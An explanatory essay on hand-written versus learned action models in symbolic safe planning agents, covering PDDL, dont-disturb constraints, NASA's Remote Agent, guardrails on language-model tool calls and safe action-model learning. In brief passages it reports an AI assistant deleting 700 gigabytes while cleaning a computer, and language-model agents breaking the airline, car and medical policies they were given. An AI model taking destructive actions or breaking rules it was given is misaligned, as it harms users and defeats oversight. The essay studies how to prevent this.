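# Hand-Written and Learned Action Models in Symbolic Safe Agents

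## How a symbolic agent plans, and what its safety guarantee assumes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that takes an agent from its present situation to a goal. A symbolic agent plans with explicit logical statements that describe the current state of the world, the goal, and the actions it can take. Its action model, also called a domain model, lists the conditions that must hold before each action (its preconditions) and the facts that the action makes true or false (its effects). Because these are all logical statements, people or programs can examine a plan before the agent carries it out, and can sometimes prove that the plan will never do a specified kind of harm.

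Such a proof is about the action model, and it holds for the world only if the model is accurate, so where the model comes from matters for safety. There are, broadly, four views on where it should come from. The oldest is that people who know the domain should write it by hand. Another is that an algorithm should learn it from records of actions an agent has already carried out. More recently, researchers have had language models draft it from ordinary text. Others accept that any model will be wrong somewhere, and let the agent plan with it under constant checking. The disagreements between these views are technical, and following them requires knowing what an action model contains and where a safety proof relies on it.

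### States, actions and valid plans

The simplest formalism in common use is STRIPS, named after a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. A STRIPS state is the set of facts that are true, and any fact not in the set counts as false. Take an agent that looks after a computer with a disk and a tape drive. If the disk holds one file, f, and the tape drive is online, the state is {on-disk(f), drive-online}. Since on-tape(f) is not in the set, there is no copy of f on tape. The predicates available for writing facts, such as on-disk and on-tape, form the model's vocabulary, and a planner cannot reason about anything the vocabulary has no predicate for. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) points out that people typically design these models for one particular task, so many side effects have no predicate.

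The same paper gives the usual definition of an action. An action a has three sets of facts: a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a). Together they determine the transition model, the function δ from a state s and an action a to the next state:

δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a) if Pre(a) ⊆ s, and undefined otherwise.

If s contains every precondition, the next state differs from s only in that the deleted facts are removed and then the added ones are included. If s lacks a precondition, the action is not applicable and there is no next state. The three lists define this function compactly. Thirty facts already allow more than a billion states, too many to write out the successor of each one under each action.

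A planning problem adds an initial state and a set of goal facts to an action model. A plan is valid if, according to that model, each action is applicable in the state the earlier actions lead to, and the final state contains the goal facts. Validity is therefore defined relative to the model, not the real world. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) explain that validity matters in practice only if the model's states, transitions and initial state are faithful enough to reality that a plan valid in the model is also valid in the real world.

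The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined for that year's planning competition. An action that copies a file to tape looks like this:

```
(:action archive
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (and (on-disk ?f) (drive-online))
  :effect (on-tape ?f))
```

The question mark denotes a variable, so one definition serves for every file. Two conventions in the PDDL manual are important for safety. The planner assumes that an action leaves a predicate unchanged unless the action's effects mention it, so it treats a forgotten effect as one that does not occur. The planner may also use an action with no preconditions anywhere, so it treats a forgotten precondition as one that the action does not need. Ghallab and colleagues foresaw that writers might not know every precondition (whether anyone can list them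 all is known as the qualification problem). They included an option that keeps the planner from using an action with unknown preconditions on its own, and allows it only inside larger procedures where those preconditions are sure to hold.

Researchers still use PDDL to define safety. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), for example, a plan is safe if it is feasible and its final count of triggered dangers does not exceed a fixed limit. The definition uses the classical preconditions, effects and transition model.

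### Two directions of error

An over-permissive model allows an action where it would fail in reality, usually because a precondition is missing. An over-restrictive model forbids an action where it would work, for instance because the writer added a condition out of caution. A model can have both faults, even within one action. Given a correct model, one can measure both. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) does so by comparing the next states that the learned and true models produce from the same state and action. A planner may return invalid plans if the learned model produces next states that the true one doesn't, and it may miss valid plans if the learned model leaves out next states that the true one produces.

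An agent with an over-restrictive model may take a longer route than it needs to, or report that there is no plan. This is the better error where the worst harm comes from acting, though in some settings failing to act also does damage. An agent with an over-permissive model carries on as if a failed step had succeeded, and later steps may depend on that success.

Wrong effects can be as serious as missing preconditions. Suppose the tape drive made room for a new file by overwriting the oldest one. If the model of the archive action left this out, the agent would not foresee the loss of the older file, even if the action's preconditions were correct. Klassen and colleagues warn of such cases, in which a plan has real-world side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict.

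### Weld and Etzioni's safe planner

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes the classic symbolic safe agent. The paper takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its motivating cases, a user orders a softbot, or software robot, to bring disk utilization below 90 per cent, and the softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up to tape.

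One remedy would be a utility function that scores every outcome. Weld and Etzioni decided against it because the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine all of them. They also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic, before each action, that the action is harmless, and judged this intractable too. Their own proposal was to restrict what a user can say about harm to constraints that a planner can check cheaply. The main one is dont-disturb, which takes a logical sentence as its argument. For the backup problem the user would write:

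dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The variable f ranges over everything, so the sentence covers each file: either it is on tape, or it still exists as a file.

The formal definition runs as follows. Let W₀ be the logical description of the initial state, let A₁, …, Aₙ be a sequence of actions that the agent can execute from there, and let Wⱼ describe the world after action Aⱼ. The sequence satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of objects for the variables in C,

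if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means "entails". Every instance of C that is true when the agent begins must still be true after each step. The agent does not have to repair violations that were there already. If the constraint is that all of a user's files be read-protected, and one file is readable at the start, the agent may leave that file as it is. This has a useful consequence. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. For constraints that require a condition to hold over an interval of time, consistency is undecidable.

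A second primitive, restore, is weaker than dont-disturb in two respects. Its condition only needs to be true again once the plan is finished, and the user's goal overrides it when the two conflict. An agent under restore(compressed(f)) may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Dont-disturb overrides the user's goal, so if the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the order.

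Ghallab and colleagues, including Weld, later used the tape constraint as an example of a safety constraint in PDDL, but with a looser meaning. A plan may break the constraint midway if it is true again at the end. An agent could then delete a file first and fetch another copy from elsewhere, which dont-disturb rules out. According to *PDDL papers*, a bibliography from ICAPS, the main planning conference, the subset of PDDL for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints along with other unused features. A later version, PDDL3, can again express conditions that must never arise during a plan, and Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed search techniques for the simplest of these.

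Weld and Etzioni's planner enforces dont-disturb while it builds the plan. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect E of that action with each constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which E would break C. If the effect makes P false and the constraint is P ∨ Q, for instance, the violation condition is that Q is false as well. When the result is that no conflict can occur, the planner goes ahead. Otherwise it has four possible responses:

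1. Disavow. If E is already true in the initial state, the action introduces nothing new, and the planner may add it.
2. Confront. If E occurs only when some condition S holds, the planner may add the action and take on a new subgoal, that S be false when the agent executes it.
3. Evade. The planner may add the action if it can ensure that the violation condition will be false afterwards. It works backwards through the action to find what must be true beforehand, and makes that a subgoal.
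4. Refuse. If none of these is possible, the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach its goal.

Suppose the softbot considers removing paper.tex. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, and the violation condition is that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner cannot use disavowal because the file exists at the start, and it cannot use confrontation because removal has its effect unconditionally. It must either evade, by archiving the file, or refuse.

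The test takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects times the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that it is harder to estimate how the constraints change the search as a whole. Refusals cut off some branches, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan and may never halt.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and is the only cause of change in the world. They also assume that each action is indivisible and that its effects are deterministic and completely predictable. Their model contains no general laws from which the planner could work out indirect consequences, so whoever writes an action must list by hand every predicate it affects. They call this requirement unpalatable, though standard in the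 field. For example, the description of moving block A from B to C must say that B is now clear, even though "clear" could be defined in terms of which block is on which.

The assumption about predictable effects also covers preconditions, which this list does not name. It includes the assumption that the written preconditions suffice, because the planner cannot predict the effects of an action that sometimes does nothing for a reason missing from its description. The agent will respect every dont-disturb constraint if the model gives the right preconditions and effects for every action in the plan, the description of the initial state is right, and nobody else interferes. The planner cannot show by its own reasoning that these conditions hold. Weld and Etzioni conclude that the most important open problem is weakening two of these assumptions, a static world and complete information.

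Recent safe planners offer guarantees of the same form. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that a planning system for a lunar rover will execute no hazardous action as long as its observations are sound, no matter how faulty the proposed plans and stored records are. The system executed no hazardous actions in 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, including some in which every entry in the records was false. A separate experiment measures how far the actual rover departs from the theorem's assumptions, and this measurement matters to a user of the rover at least as much as the theorem.

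### The disk-cleaning agent

A simplified version of the softbot is enough to show how the conditional can fail. The problem is still current. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported on a developer who wanted to clear space-consuming junk from a computer and whose AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. Unlike that assistant, the simplified softbot is a symbolic planner with a safety proof, but it still loses a file.

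The agent must free disk space without losing files. Its vocabulary has five predicates: on-disk(f), on-tape(f), drive-online, tape-has-space and space-freed, which is the goal. Its two actions are delete(f) and archive(f). Deleting requires the file to be on disk; it removes on-disk(f) and adds space-freed. Archiving adds on-tape(f). In reality, archive(f) requires the file to be on disk, the tape drive to be online and the tape to have space. The engineer who wrote the model included the first two preconditions but forgot the third, as in the PDDL definition above, so the model is over-permissive. The constraint dont-disturb(on-disk(f) ∨ on-tape(f)) means that each file is on disk or on tape.

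Suppose the tape is full at the start. The initial state is then {on-disk(f), drive-online}. This description is complete and correct, and it omits tape-has-space because the tape is full. The only mistake is in the preconditions of archive. Suppose also that on a full tape the archive command writes nothing and returns no error.

To achieve space-freed, the planner can use delete(f). Deletion makes on-disk(f) false, which would break the constraint if f is not on tape. The planner cannot disavow or confront this threat, for the same reasons as with paper.tex, so it tries to evade it. Deleting f from the disk does not affect the tape, so f must be on tape before the deletion. The action archive(f) puts it there, and both of its written preconditions hold. The plan is archive(f), then delete(f).

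| Moment | State in the model | State in the world | Is f on disk or on tape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {on-disk(f), drive-online} | {on-disk(f), drive-online} | Yes in both |
| After archive(f) | {on-disk(f), on-tape(f), drive-online} | {on-disk(f), drive-online} | Yes in both |
| After delete(f) | {on-tape(f), drive-online, space-freed} | {drive-online, space-freed} | Yes in the model, no in the world |

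According to the model, every step is applicable, the goal is true at the end, and the constraint holds throughout, but in the world the first step changes nothing and the second destroys the only copy of f. The error is in the description of the archive command, while the harm comes from delete(f), whose description is correct, so an engineer who reviewed only the dangerous commands would find nothing wrong. The goal is true in both columns, so a user who checks disk usage afterwards sees a success. A validator, a program that checks a plan against an action model, would accept this plan because it would work through the states in the model's column. If the archive command had returned an error, an agent that stops on errors would never have reached the deletion.

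If tape-has-space is a precondition of archive, the action is not applicable in the initial state, and neither of the agent's actions can make space on the tape. Evasion therefore fails, the planner does not add delete(f), and the disk stays full. A sufficiently over-restrictive model would also have saved the file. For example, if the engineer had required a completely empty tape, the planner would still have left out delete(f) here, but it would also leave it out when the tape was half full and the agent could have archived the file and freed the space safely.

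## The case for writing the model by hand

An engineer who found out why the disk-cleaning agent lost a file could repair its model in a minute by adding tape-has-space to the preconditions of the archive action. The agent would need no new data or training, and all its later plans would respect the condition. Supporters of hand-written models regard this kind of repair as typical. They argue that the assumptions in such a model are written where other people can read and question them, that the model can cover dangerous cases nobody has ever seen happen, and that changing a rule requires only editing the text.

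McIlraith (2000), in *Modeling and Programming Devices and Web Agents*, shows how explicit the assumptions in a hand-written model can be. In the paper's example, a power plant has a pump that supplies water to a boiler, and operators can also fill the system manually. The engineer writes general laws, such as that the pump and the manual filling are never on together. A compilation procedure then derives preconditions from these laws, such as that an operator can turn on the pump only while manual filling is off. This saves some of the labour that Weld and Etzioni found unpalatable. McIlraith also states an assumption that most modellers leave unsaid, the "Completeness Assumption" that whoever wrote the axioms "has done his/her job properly" and has captured everything that can affect the system.

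The argument about changing rules is aimed mainly at reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns its behaviour from rewards over many trials. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, point out that the requirements on a deployed agent often change in ways that are easy to state, such as "Tool X now requires supervisor approval". Retraining the agent for this is expensive, and afterwards it is hard to tell which changes in its behaviour come from the new rule and which from accidents of the new data. They propose that the agent consult an editable specification G before each action. If C(s, a, G) = 1 means that G forbids action a in state s, the agent may choose only from the set

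A_G(s) = {a ∈ A : C(s, a, G) = 0}.

Editing a constraint changes which actions are available to the agent from its next step, without changing its learned behaviour. Khandelwal and colleagues argue for this approach without experiments, and they concede two difficulties. The agent may perform poorly with the remaining actions because it has had little practice with them. The edit may also have no effect, or the wrong one, if its symbols do not correspond to what the agent can observe. The engineer of the disk-cleaning agent would have had this second problem if the vocabulary had lacked a predicate for tape space. To add one, the engineer would have had to write code that reads the state of the actual tape.

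### From vocabulary to tested model

An engineer first chooses the vocabulary and writes a schema, or general description, of each action. The engineer then runs a planner on sample problems, looks for wrong or missing plans, and revises the vocabulary or schemas to fix them.

Even a tiny domain requires many decisions. In *On the Logical Specification of Probabilistic Transition Models*, Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer (2013) describe a robot that can grab, drink from, weigh and replace a can of oil. Three features (whether the can is full, whether the robot has drunk and whether it is holding something) give eight conceivable states. For each action, the engineer has to say when the robot can perform it, how likely each outcome is, and what stays the same.

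A default has to fill in anything the engineer leaves out. For example, when the robot grabs at a full can, it gets hold of the can with probability 0.7. An engineer might describe the remaining 0.3 only as "not holding the can", without saying whether the can is still full or the robot has knocked it over. One default assumes the can stays full in all these cases, and another assumes it stays full in half of them. Rens and colleagues split the 0.3 into 0.2 and 0.1 in their diagram of this action, so neither default would give the right numbers. They see no clear way to choose between the defaults without domain knowledge.

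### NASA's Remote Agent

This work is unusually well documented for NASA's Remote Agent, the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. It controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of five days in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three components. A planner turned goals, such as thrusting for at most 12 hours, into a schedule of activities. An executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone compared sensor readings with models of the spacecraft's parts to work out what had failed. Each component had its own hand-written model.

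The planner placed activities and states on parallel timelines instead of using STRIPS, and its model listed constraints between them. One constraint required the spacecraft to keep its camera pointed at an asteroid while photographing it. If the spacecraft was facing elsewhere, the planner scheduled a turn. Constraints like this serve as preconditions. The model covered only part of the mission. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) count just 11 activities that the planner could command, including some that only injected simulated faults.

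Livingstone's models support the claim about rare cases. Engineers listed in advance the ways each part might fail. A thruster valve, for example, could be working, stuck closed or in an "unknown" state, which allowed for behaviour they had not foreseen. Since real faults were unlikely during the experiment, the team simulated some by feeding the agent false sensor readings. In one scenario, the spacecraft drifts from its intended attitude, and Livingstone infers that one of a particular pair of valves is stuck closed. It then recommends a control mode that solves the problem whichever valve is stuck. The engineers gave the power buses no failure states because they considered a failure there too unlikely, and too fatal, to be worth diagnosing. They recorded this decision, so a reviewer can read it and disagree.

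To test the planner, the team wrote a separate set of requirements in logic, since there was little point in checking the model against itself, as Smith and colleagues remark. Spacecraft engineers reviewed an English translation of the requirements, and a program checked each test plan against the logical version. A round of 289 test cases took about six work-weeks, of which running the tests took only a tenth of a week. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, largely because the model and the software around it kept changing, and another week and a half reviewing the results.

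The tests and other checks found 193 bugs. In 51 cases the planner produced incorrect plans, and in 33 it failed to produce a plan in time; the others concerned interfaces and the planning engine. Two systematic sets of tests caught 42 of the 51 correctness bugs. The other nine were found through separate interface tests or incidentally during development. Over the whole project, Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports, some of them requests or reminders. The planner accounted for 233 of the reports. About 45 per cent of those 233 concerned its model, and less than 10 per cent concerned its reasoning engine.

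These records qualify the claim that a written model makes its assumptions explicit. Bernard and colleagues found even small changes laborious to check because parts of the model interacted in unexpected ways, and they suggest that different parts may have rested on conflicting, unwritten assumptions. The testers also wrongly assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, when some could take over an hour. One bug appeared only for certain combinations of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next session of asteroid photography, and the length of the turn before it. The systematic tests, which covered pairs of values, missed this bug, and a reviewer could also miss it after reading each constraint and finding it correct.

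The project's experience with late changes was mixed. Two months before the flight, managers decided that the agent must not switch off the camera after each use and must thrust for no more than 12 hours. The team soon had a new two-day scenario ready, which the managers viewed very favourably. It kept the camera on by simulating a fault that made the camera's switch appear stuck throughout. But a review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including six of the last ten, because each would have required another round of tests on slow and heavily booked equipment. Even when an edit was small, the team could not validate the whole system again. For the same reason, it gave up some corrections to the models and instead adopted flight rules that kept the spacecraft out of the affected situations.

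The planner worked in flight. The experiment began on 17 May, and the next morning the agent failed to stop the ion engine on schedule because two parts of the executive's code were waiting for each other. This timing error had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The team stopped the experiment, prepared a six-hour scenario overnight and met the remaining objectives on 21 May. During that second run, a lost message left the agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, which turned out to be harmless. Work on preconditions would not have prevented this error, because an agent's estimate of the state can be wrong even if its action model is right.

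Neither fault lay in the planner's model, and Smith and colleagues report no planner faults in flight. This is good evidence for the scenarios the agent flew, but weak evidence for others. Most of the tests were variations on the scenarios the team expected to fly, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of the planner's reliability. They also note that the separate requirements "may be incomplete", in which case a plan could pass every check and still be unsafe.

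Remote Agent cost $8 million from the first prototype to the flight. That sum also paid for the reasoning engines and their integration with the spacecraft, so the models alone cost far less. Bernard and colleagues still call acquiring knowledge for the models a bottleneck. Each component had its own modelling team, so understanding how the agent commanded one subsystem could mean talking to three people. Bernard and colleagues recommend tools that would let spacecraft engineers write the models themselves. They also report that the models, which described the spacecraft at a fairly abstract level, needed little adjustment as engineers learned more about the hardware. By 2005 ICAPS had a workshop on the problem, the *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, and its programme included tools for inspecting domain models.

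### Guardrails on tool calls

Hand-written preconditions now also appear in systems that have no symbolic planner. Many AI agents consist of a language model that decides which software tools to call, and in what order. A symbolic guardrail is ordinary program code that checks a call and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of an airline's customer-service agent. Before it runs cancel_ticket, the program verifies that the ticket belongs to the user who is asking. Another of the airline's rules is that the agent may not cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. In PDDL, the two rules together would look like this:

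```
(:action cancel-ticket
  :parameters (?user ?ticket)
  :precondition (and (owns ?user ?ticket)
                     (not (partly-flown ?ticket)))
  :effect (cancelled ?ticket))
```

These preconditions express what the airline permits. The unguarded tool could cancel a stranger's ticket, so the model is deliberately more restrictive than the tool. Once the check is built into the tool, forbidden calls fail and the model is accurate again.

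The guardrail also checks the airline's database at the moment of the call, whereas a planner checks preconditions against the state it predicts. A guardrail on the delete command that looked for the file on the actual tape would have blocked the disk-cleaning agent's deletion, even though the description of the archive command was wrong. But a guardrail has no list of effects, so a planner cannot use it to predict the result of a series of calls.

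As in planning, the vocabulary limits what a rule can check. The airline's original tool took only a ticket number, so a rule could not compare the user with the ticket's owner until Hong and colleagues added a parameter for the user's identity. They made such additions to 6 of 16 airline tools and to 6 of 8 tools for handling medical records. An agent acting for a stranger could still pass the check by supplying the owner's identity, unless another rule required that value to match the person who had logged in.

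Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents. Of these, 61 per cent gave the agent no safety or security requirements, and another 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks stated rules precisely enough to check whether the agent had followed them.

They then took the written policies of two of these seven, for the airline agent and for a voice assistant in a car, and had language models generate a policy for a third domain, medical records. After setting aside statements that were not requirements on the agent, they judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74 per cent). Those they judged enforceable were 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only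 simple measures, such as checking the arguments of a call or asking the user to confirm it. The requirements they judged that guardrails could not enforce included rules about tone, bans on invented information, and rules with terms that call for judgment. Under one airline rule, for example, the agent may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks for it.

The benchmarks are themselves hand-written domains, and some contain the kinds of error discussed here. In the airline benchmark, the rule about flown trips is in the agent's instructions, but the tool is over-permissive because it does not check the rule. An agent that overlooks the rule can therefore cancel a trip after the flight. In a customer-relations benchmark, Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. Answering one is scored as correct and answering the other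 as a breach of privacy, so no single rule could satisfy both.

The experiments measured the effect of guardrails on agents based on the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents had the full policy in their instructions whether or not guardrails were in place.

| Domain and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, guardrails |
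|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every row. This follows from the design, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the guardrails enforce, and the guardrails block every call that breaks one. The experiment measures how often agents without guardrails break the rules they are given, but not harms that no rule covers. In a separate set of medical tasks, in which simulated users tried to talk the agent into a violation, the rate without guardrails was 62 per cent.

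The figures for task success are more informative, since a common worry is that guardrails stop agents from doing their work. Success rose in all four comparisons, though the differences for the airline were not statistically significant. Nor was the medical result when compared with an earlier design, in which the agent composed its own web requests and succeeded in 64 per cent of tasks. The experiments therefore give some evidence that guardrails improve task success, and no sign that they reduce it. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked call returns a message explaining which rule it broke, so the agent can try something else when it might otherwise have finished with the wrong result.

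### The cost of writing rules and the risk of omitting one

The usual objection to hand-written models is that they take too much work, and Remote Agent supports it, since skilled engineers spent years on a system whose planner commanded 11 activities. But an agent with a narrow job needs few rules. Hong and colleagues found that all five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole concern agents with a fixed range of tasks and a limited set of tools, and most of the rules they could enforce took only a simple check. This argument does little to support guarantees for advanced AI that depend on a model of the world at large, but it applies to the many commercial agents with narrow jobs.

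The work of writing a model by hand also depends on how the rules interact. Remote Agent's planner had to satisfy all its constraints at once, over a schedule of several days and within a time limit, and many of the late problems came from the way constraints combined. Most of the rules for tool calls seem to be largely independent. An ownership check on a ticket, for example, works the same way whatever other checks surround it. A narrow domain with independent rules takes little work to model, but one with tightly connected rules can still take a lot.

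Rules can also be left out, and this can be a serious problem even when writing them takes little work. The medical assistant had only eight tools, but an automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them, produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many overlapped, and some made no sense for the available tools. To keep the work manageable, Hong and colleagues sampled 4 per cent, merged similar ones and sampled again, which left 38. They then added 50 that a language model had written directly. This gave them a plausible policy, which was all their study needed, but a hospital would need to know which important requirements had been left out.

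The team did not implement ten of the study's selected requirements that guardrails could have enforced, because it lacked the medical knowledge. One concerned the appropriate dosage units for different medications. A programmer could write such a check in a few lines once a pharmacist had supplied the units, so the obstacle was expertise rather than the labour of writing. The disk-cleaning agent's model was even smaller, and the missing precondition would have added one term to one line.

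Developers can estimate how long it will take to write and test the rules they know about, but they have no comparable way to estimate the rules they have missed, because nothing in the model shows where a rule is missing. Tests reveal an omission only if they happen to create the relevant situation and something independent of the model detects the bad result. Programs that automatically repair faulty models also need evidence of a fault. Remote Agent's separate requirements were meant to provide an independent standard. Such requirements can catch an omission unless the people who write and review them overlook the same thing as the people who wrote the model.

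## The case for learning the model from successful executions

Someone who writes an action model by hand starts from an empty list of preconditions and adds those that come to mind. PDDL treats any condition left off the list as unnecessary, which is how the disk-cleaning agent lost its file. Safe Action Model (SAM) learning starts with every condition the vocabulary can express as a precondition of each action, and removes one only when a record shows that the action worked without it. This way, no precondition is left out because someone forgot it.

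*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) introduced the method for agents whose actions must not fail, or that could not replan after a failure. Its example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. Such agents cannot learn by trial and error, so they have to learn from traces of plans that someone else, perhaps a human operator, has already executed successfully.

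Earlier algorithms also learned from traces, but they looked only for a model consistent with the traces, meaning one that could have produced them. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) points out that this requirement is weak, because a model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every trace the world can produce, and no model with those effects could be more permissive.

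### Three rules and a cautious default

A trace alternates between states and actions, and the algorithm cuts it into transitions, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. It is convenient here to list false facts as well as true ones. A literal is a fact or its negation, so an action that deletes on-disk(f) has the effect "not on-disk(f)". Three rules follow from what preconditions and effects are:

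1. A literal that was false before the action is not a precondition, since the action worked without it.
2. A literal that is false after the action is not an effect, since an effect would have made it true.
3. A literal that was false before and true after is an effect, since nothing else could have changed it.

A literal that was true before every recorded execution may be a precondition or a coincidence, and the rules cannot distinguish the two. SAM learning keeps every precondition that rule 1 has not ruled out and includes only the effects that rule 3 has established. It starts with an empty list of effects, so it never needs rule 2.

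Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's vocabulary has a sixth predicate, night, which gives twelve literals for the action archive(f). An operator archives a file one night, with the drive online and space on the tape. The operator does the same on another night after freeing some disk space, and later once during the day.

| Traces so far | Preconditions kept for archive(f) | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | All twelve literals, which contradict each other, so no state allows the action | None |
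| One at night | on-disk(f), drive-online, tape-has-space, night, not on-tape(f), not space-freed | on-tape(f) |
| Two at night | on-disk(f), drive-online, tape-has-space, night, not on-tape(f) | on-tape(f) |
| Two at night, one by day | on-disk(f), drive-online, tape-has-space, not on-tape(f) | on-tape(f) |

The learned model includes tape-has-space, the precondition that the engineer forgot, from the start, and no successful trace can remove it. But the model also includes the superfluous precondition "night". If the disk fills up at noon, an agent that has learned from only the two night traces finds no plan and leaves the disk full until evening. Those traces don't justify dropping "night", because they are consistent with somebody taking the tape away every morning. Adding the daytime trace removes the precondition. "Not on-tape(f)" is also superfluous, and it stays until a trace shows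 the operator archiving a file that is already on tape, but the agent has little reason to archive such a file anyway.

Unnecessary preconditions of this kind also appear in experiments. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) tested algorithms derived from this one on standard planning domains. In a planetary rover domain, the learned model let a rover transmit rock data only if it also carried equipment for analysing soil. In a domain based on Minecraft, the goal was to make a pogo stick. Every recorded action took place before the agent had one, so not having a pogo stick became a precondition of every action in the model.

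### Why every plan valid in the learned model works

Write pre\*(a) and eff\*(a) for the real preconditions and effects of an action a, and pre(a) and eff(a) for the learned ones. Stern and Juba define a model as safe if, for every state s and action a,

if pre(a) ⊆ s, then pre\*(a) ⊆ s, and a leads from s to the same next state in both models.

The proof that SAM learning produces such a model has three steps.

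First, the learned preconditions include all the real ones: pre\*(a) ⊆ pre(a). The algorithm starts with every literal in pre(a) and removes only those that were false when the action succeeded, which cannot be real preconditions. So whenever the learned model allows an action, the action works in reality.

Second, eff(a) ⊆ eff\*(a), so the learned model never predicts a change that does not happen. The algorithm adds a literal to eff(a) only if the literal became true during an observed execution of a, and nothing but the action could have made it true.

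The third step deals with effects that the traces have not confirmed. Suppose a literal l is a real effect of a but is missing from eff(a). Then l was true after every recorded execution of a. It was also true before every one, since otherwise the algorithm would have added it to eff(a). Rule 1 therefore never removed l from pre(a), so the learned model allows a only where l is already true. In those states, the model predicts the same result with or without l in eff(a).

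This situation would arise if an operator only archived files that were already on tape. The learned model would omit the effect that makes archiving useful, which is putting the file on tape. It would also require the file to be on tape beforehand. The planner could therefore never use the action to make a backup, though it would always predict the action's result correctly.

The model and the world therefore agree after the first action of a plan, and so after each later action until the goal. Juba and colleagues add that a less restrictive model cannot be proved safe from the same traces. Each precondition the algorithm keeps is real in some possible world that fits all the traces, so a learner that dropped it would risk producing plans that fail.

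### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because its assumptions do much of the work:

- The vocabulary can express every real precondition and effect.
- The traces give the whole state before and after each action, without errors.
- Every recorded action met its real preconditions.
- Each action has the same effects every time, whatever the state.
- Preconditions and effects are plain conjunctions of literals, with no "or".
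- Nothing changes the state except the recorded action.
- The rules of the world are the same when the agent acts as when the traces were made, and the agent knows its initial state.

If the vocabulary lacks tape-has-space, the same three traces give archive(f) the preconditions on-disk(f), drive-online and "not on-tape(f)". The tape had space on all three occasions, but no state recorded it. On a full tape the planner will archive f, delete it and lose it, just as it did with the hand-written model. The proof fails at its first step, because pre\*(a) now contains a condition that was never in pre(a).

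Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, consider the related case of a predicate that is in the vocabulary but whose value is hidden in every state. Any action might then require the predicate to be true or to be false, so no safe model can allow any action. An agent without the predicate has the same evidence about tape space, and it allows the action only because its learning algorithm has no symbol for tape space.

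The assumption about successful executions matters just as much for this agent, because its archive command fails silently. Suppose the operator once ran the command on a full tape, and the log recorded a success although nothing was written. Rule 1 would then remove tape-has-space from the preconditions, even if the vocabulary included it. Rule 2 would expose the mistake, because the file was not on tape afterwards, although other traces prove that on-tape(f) is an effect. But the algorithm as Juba and colleagues write it never applies rule 2, so an engineer who suspects silent failures should add that check back.

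Learning still requires human work, but of a different kind. Someone writing a model by hand has to remember that archiving depends on tape space. With SAM learning, someone has to think to record tape space, for whatever reason, and make sure the log is accurate.

### How many traces are enough

None of this depends on the number of traces. With no traces the learned model contains no usable actions and is trivially safe. More traces make it more useful, and the theory can say how much more. Stern and Juba suppose that planning problems come from some fixed but unknown probability distribution, and that each trace solves a problem drawn independently from it. They ask how many traces make it likely, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learned model will fail to solve a new solvable problem from the same distribution with probability at most ε. It is enough to have

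m ≥ (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

traces, where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can take.

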